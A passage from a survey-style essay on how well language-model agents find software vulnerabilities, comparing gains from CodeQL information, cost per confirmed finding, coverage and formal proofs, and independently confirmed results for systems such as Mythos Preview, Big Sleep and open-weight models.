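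The part of the study most relevant to memory errors has the least data. It used 21 files from C and C++ projects in CyberGym, each with a known vulnerability. With the CodeQL information, Composer-2.5's score rose from 17 to 19, GPT-5.5's from 14 to 15, GLM-5.1's from 8 to 10 and Gemma's from 4 to 5. It is mildly encouraging that all four scores rose, but gains of one or two bugs could come from chance, and the models were told which file to examine.

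Even the setups without CodeQL used simple patterns to choose files. The study therefore measures the value of extra information about the code, not the value of static analysis for deciding where to look, which is what SAILOR and OpenAnt mainly use it for.

### Cost and coverage

A count of bugs leaves out the cost of finding them. Static analysis can make a scan much cheaper by reducing how much code an expensive model reads, as OpenAnt's filter did. An unrestricted search by a strong agent may find more bugs, but a maintainer with a small budget may be unable to run one on every release.

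Cheaper models can also save money, and they no longer look much weaker. In a separate test of 24 combinations of models and agent software on the TypeScript service, Galea Curmi and Wilde found that GLM-5.3-Flash averaged 93.5 confirmed security findings per run, more than GPT-5.5's 86.5. It cost about $0.05 per finding, compared with $1.25 for GPT-5.5. Neither cost includes the later independent review. GLM-5.3-Flash did not use CodeQL, so the argument that cheap models need an analyzer may not hold for long.

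The 24 combinations together found 265 distinct vulnerabilities, and the best one found 160 in two runs. A single run found between 68% and 91% of what the same model found in two. A team with money left over could spend it on a second run, a different model or a static analyzer, but nobody has shown which would find the most memory errors in C.

It is harder to know what a search has covered. Rohlf (2026), in *Using Claude to reduce the attack surface of code*, points out that fixing one critical vulnerability "tells you nothing about the vulnerabilities that remain". An agent's log can show that the agent opened a file, but not that it considered every way the code could fail. A taint analyzer applies the same rule to every source and sink on its list, and a person can inspect the list and repeat the analysis after each change. Path limits and unresolved function pointers can still hide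 real flows from the analyzer, but a person can look for these gaps.

Rohlf uses a model to map the code that outsiders can reach, so developers can remove or restrict whatever a particular installation does not need. Doing so makes the remaining bugs harder to reach, even if nobody finds them.

Formal proofs establish coverage much more firmly. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. According to Lbath and colleagues, the proofs rule out crashes from 239 entry points for inputs up to a fixed size. Strong models may thus reduce the need for a separate static analyzer in one sense, while making much stricter analysis practical.

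### Independent evidence and open-weight models

Most of the figures for Big Sleep and Claude come from the companies that built them. Lbath and colleagues tried to separate such reports from results that outsiders had confirmed. AI agents collected and scored the evidence, and two of the researchers reviewed every step of the resulting timeline. The team rated each system on how much of the work people still did and how many of its delivered results were correct.

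The strongest results in discovering and confirming vulnerabilities have independent support. Outside firms had assessed 1,752 findings from Mythos Preview by May 2026 and confirmed 90.6% of them. This earned Mythos Preview the survey's highest grade for correctness, which requires expert-level results in code that people and fuzzers had examined for years. Google's Big Sleep also has a good record, as developers had fixed the bugs in 82 of its 87 publicly listed reports by October.

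The survey also gives high ratings to systems that use program analysis. It dates the first expert-level results from an agent to May 2025, when maintainers had confirmed or fixed 94% of RepoAudit's new bugs. It cites Revelio as part of its evidence that publicly available systems can find and confirm bugs at that level without human help. The survey measures correctness as the share of reported bugs that are real, because nobody knows how many bugs a system missed. The ratings therefore do not show whether agents that use static analysis find more bugs than agents that don't.

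Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, match closed models' scores on security benchmarks about eight months later. In documented use on real software, the delay was about 10 months for mostly correct results and 14 months for expert-level results. Lbath and colleagues treat these longer delays as upper limits, because someone has to use a model and publish the results before they can be included in the survey.

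The expert-level result for open-weight models is weak evidence about C because the code tested was TypeScript. In that study, by Galea Curmi and Wilde, 94.5% of the security findings from DeepSeek V4 Pro proved valid. An earlier result is more relevant. In April 2026, the developers of Chrome, which is written largely in C++, confirmed vulnerabilities that an agent had found with the open-weight model Kimi K2.5. The survey gives this result a lower grade, meaning that most such findings are real but each one still needs checking.
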